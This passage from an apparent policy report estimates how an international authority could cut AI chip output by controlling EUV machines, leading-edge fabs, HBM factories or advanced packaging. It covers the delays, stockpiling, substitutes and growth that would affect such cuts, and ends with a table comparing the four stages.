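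An authority that owned ASML could choose only which fabs to supply. Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 of 88 EUV machines in 2027, according to Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. To halve output, the authority would have to withhold 44 machines, and it could start with all of TSMC's, since TSMC makes most AI dies. But TSMC would keep the machines it already owned, and could move phone work off them to make room for AI dies. Memory makers have overtaken logic makers in orders for ASML's machines, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. The authority could instead withhold machines from memory makers, but that would worsen the shortage of ordinary memory.

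A refusal at the fab takes longer to affect customers than one at the packaging plant. Epoch AI's 10-week lag for logic starts when the fab finishes a wafer, after about three months of production. If the authority refused new AI wafers but finished those in progress, sales of AI chips would fall after more than five months. If it also held back finished wafers, sales would fall after about 10 weeks.

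### Stocks, substitutes and growth

Nvidia's inventory would cover the shortfall for the first few months. If three quarters of its inventory in January 2026 was for AI chips, as Epoch AI roughly assumes, it had $6.6 billion of finished AI chips, valued at cost. These included most of the 700,000 or so H200s that Epoch AI says were unsold at the end of 2025. Nvidia was using $13.4 billion of components a quarter, so a 44 percent cut would have left it about $5.9 billion short each quarter. Its finished chips could have filled that gap for a little over three months. It had only about two weeks' supply of unused HBM, on Epoch's assumptions.

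Stockpiling before a treaty took effect would be a larger problem, especially for the owner of the fabs. At their 2025 share of wafers, AI companies could have outbid phone makers for another 12 of every 100 while governments negotiated. A year of this would have given them an extra year's worth of dies, enough to make up for a halving for two years if they could also get enough memory. At their 2027 share of 86 percent, only 14 of every 100 wafers would be left to buy, and buying all of them for a year would make up for a halving for about four months. Order control over the fabs will therefore be harder to undermine by stockpiling in 2027 than it was in 2025, though less convenient for the authority.

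If HBM output were halved, chip designers would probably respond first by putting less of it on each chip. If every designer used a third less, as Nvidia's B200 does compared with its B300, the memory that would have supplied 56 percent of the original number of chips would be enough for 83 percent. Each chip would serve fewer users at once, so the loss of useful computing would be larger than 17 percent. Chips with ordinary memory could fill part of the gap.

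The result for packaging depends on how many companies the authority owns. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng 2026) gives TSMC's 2026 capacity target as 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Suppose outside packagers can handle another 55,000, the middle of the TrendForce forecast quoted in the section on packaging. If the authority owned only TSMC's plants, halving their output would remove about 35 percent of the combined total. AI output would fall to about 77 percent, and the outside packagers would then try to expand. If the authority owned all the plants, halving their output would cut AI output to 59 percent, where it would stay until somebody built new lines.

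A company that lost access to leading-edge fabs could go back to 7-nanometre chips, which an authority over leading-edge fabs would not control. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in the interview, pointing out that the raw speed of Nvidia's chips has improved only about threefold since 7 nanometres for the same kind of arithmetic. Dylan Patel replied that companies might do it if desperate enough, but would lose much more than a factor of three. Operators have to split a large model over many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, was already running a model across 160 processors. Designing new chips for the old process would also take time, so the switch would do little to soften a halving in its first year.

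Rapid growth would undo a single cut fairly soon. Half of TSMC's packaging target for 2026 is 62,500 wafers a month, slightly less than TSMC had a year earlier. Half of 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month is 90,000, about what TSMC shipped in the second quarter of 2025. If the authority halved packaging once and then let it double every year as before, output would return to its old level in 12 months. To keep AI chip output at half of what it would otherwise be, the authority would also have to limit expansion every year.

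### The four stages compared

Halving HBM output is the only one of these cuts that would benefit other industries. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of all DRAM by capacity in 2026, and that each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory. If memory makers moved half their HBM wafers to ordinary memory, the supply of ordinary memory would rise by about 14 to 19 percent.

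The table assumes that the authority owns the whole stage, and the losses are before any stockpiling or substitution.

| Stage | AI chips lost, volume control | AI chips lost, order control | Delay before sales fall | Damage to other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | None at first; at most 18% by the end of 2028 | Not available | A year or more | Slower growth in phone, PC and memory chips |
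| Leading-edge fabs | None in 2025; 0–17% in 2026; about 42% in 2027 | 50% | 10 weeks, or over five months if wafers in progress are finished | Severe with volume control; very little with order control |
| HBM factories | 44–50% | 50% | About 8 weeks, or five months if only new wafers stop | None; more ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | About 41% | 50% | About 8 weeks | Small, mainly some server and networking chips |
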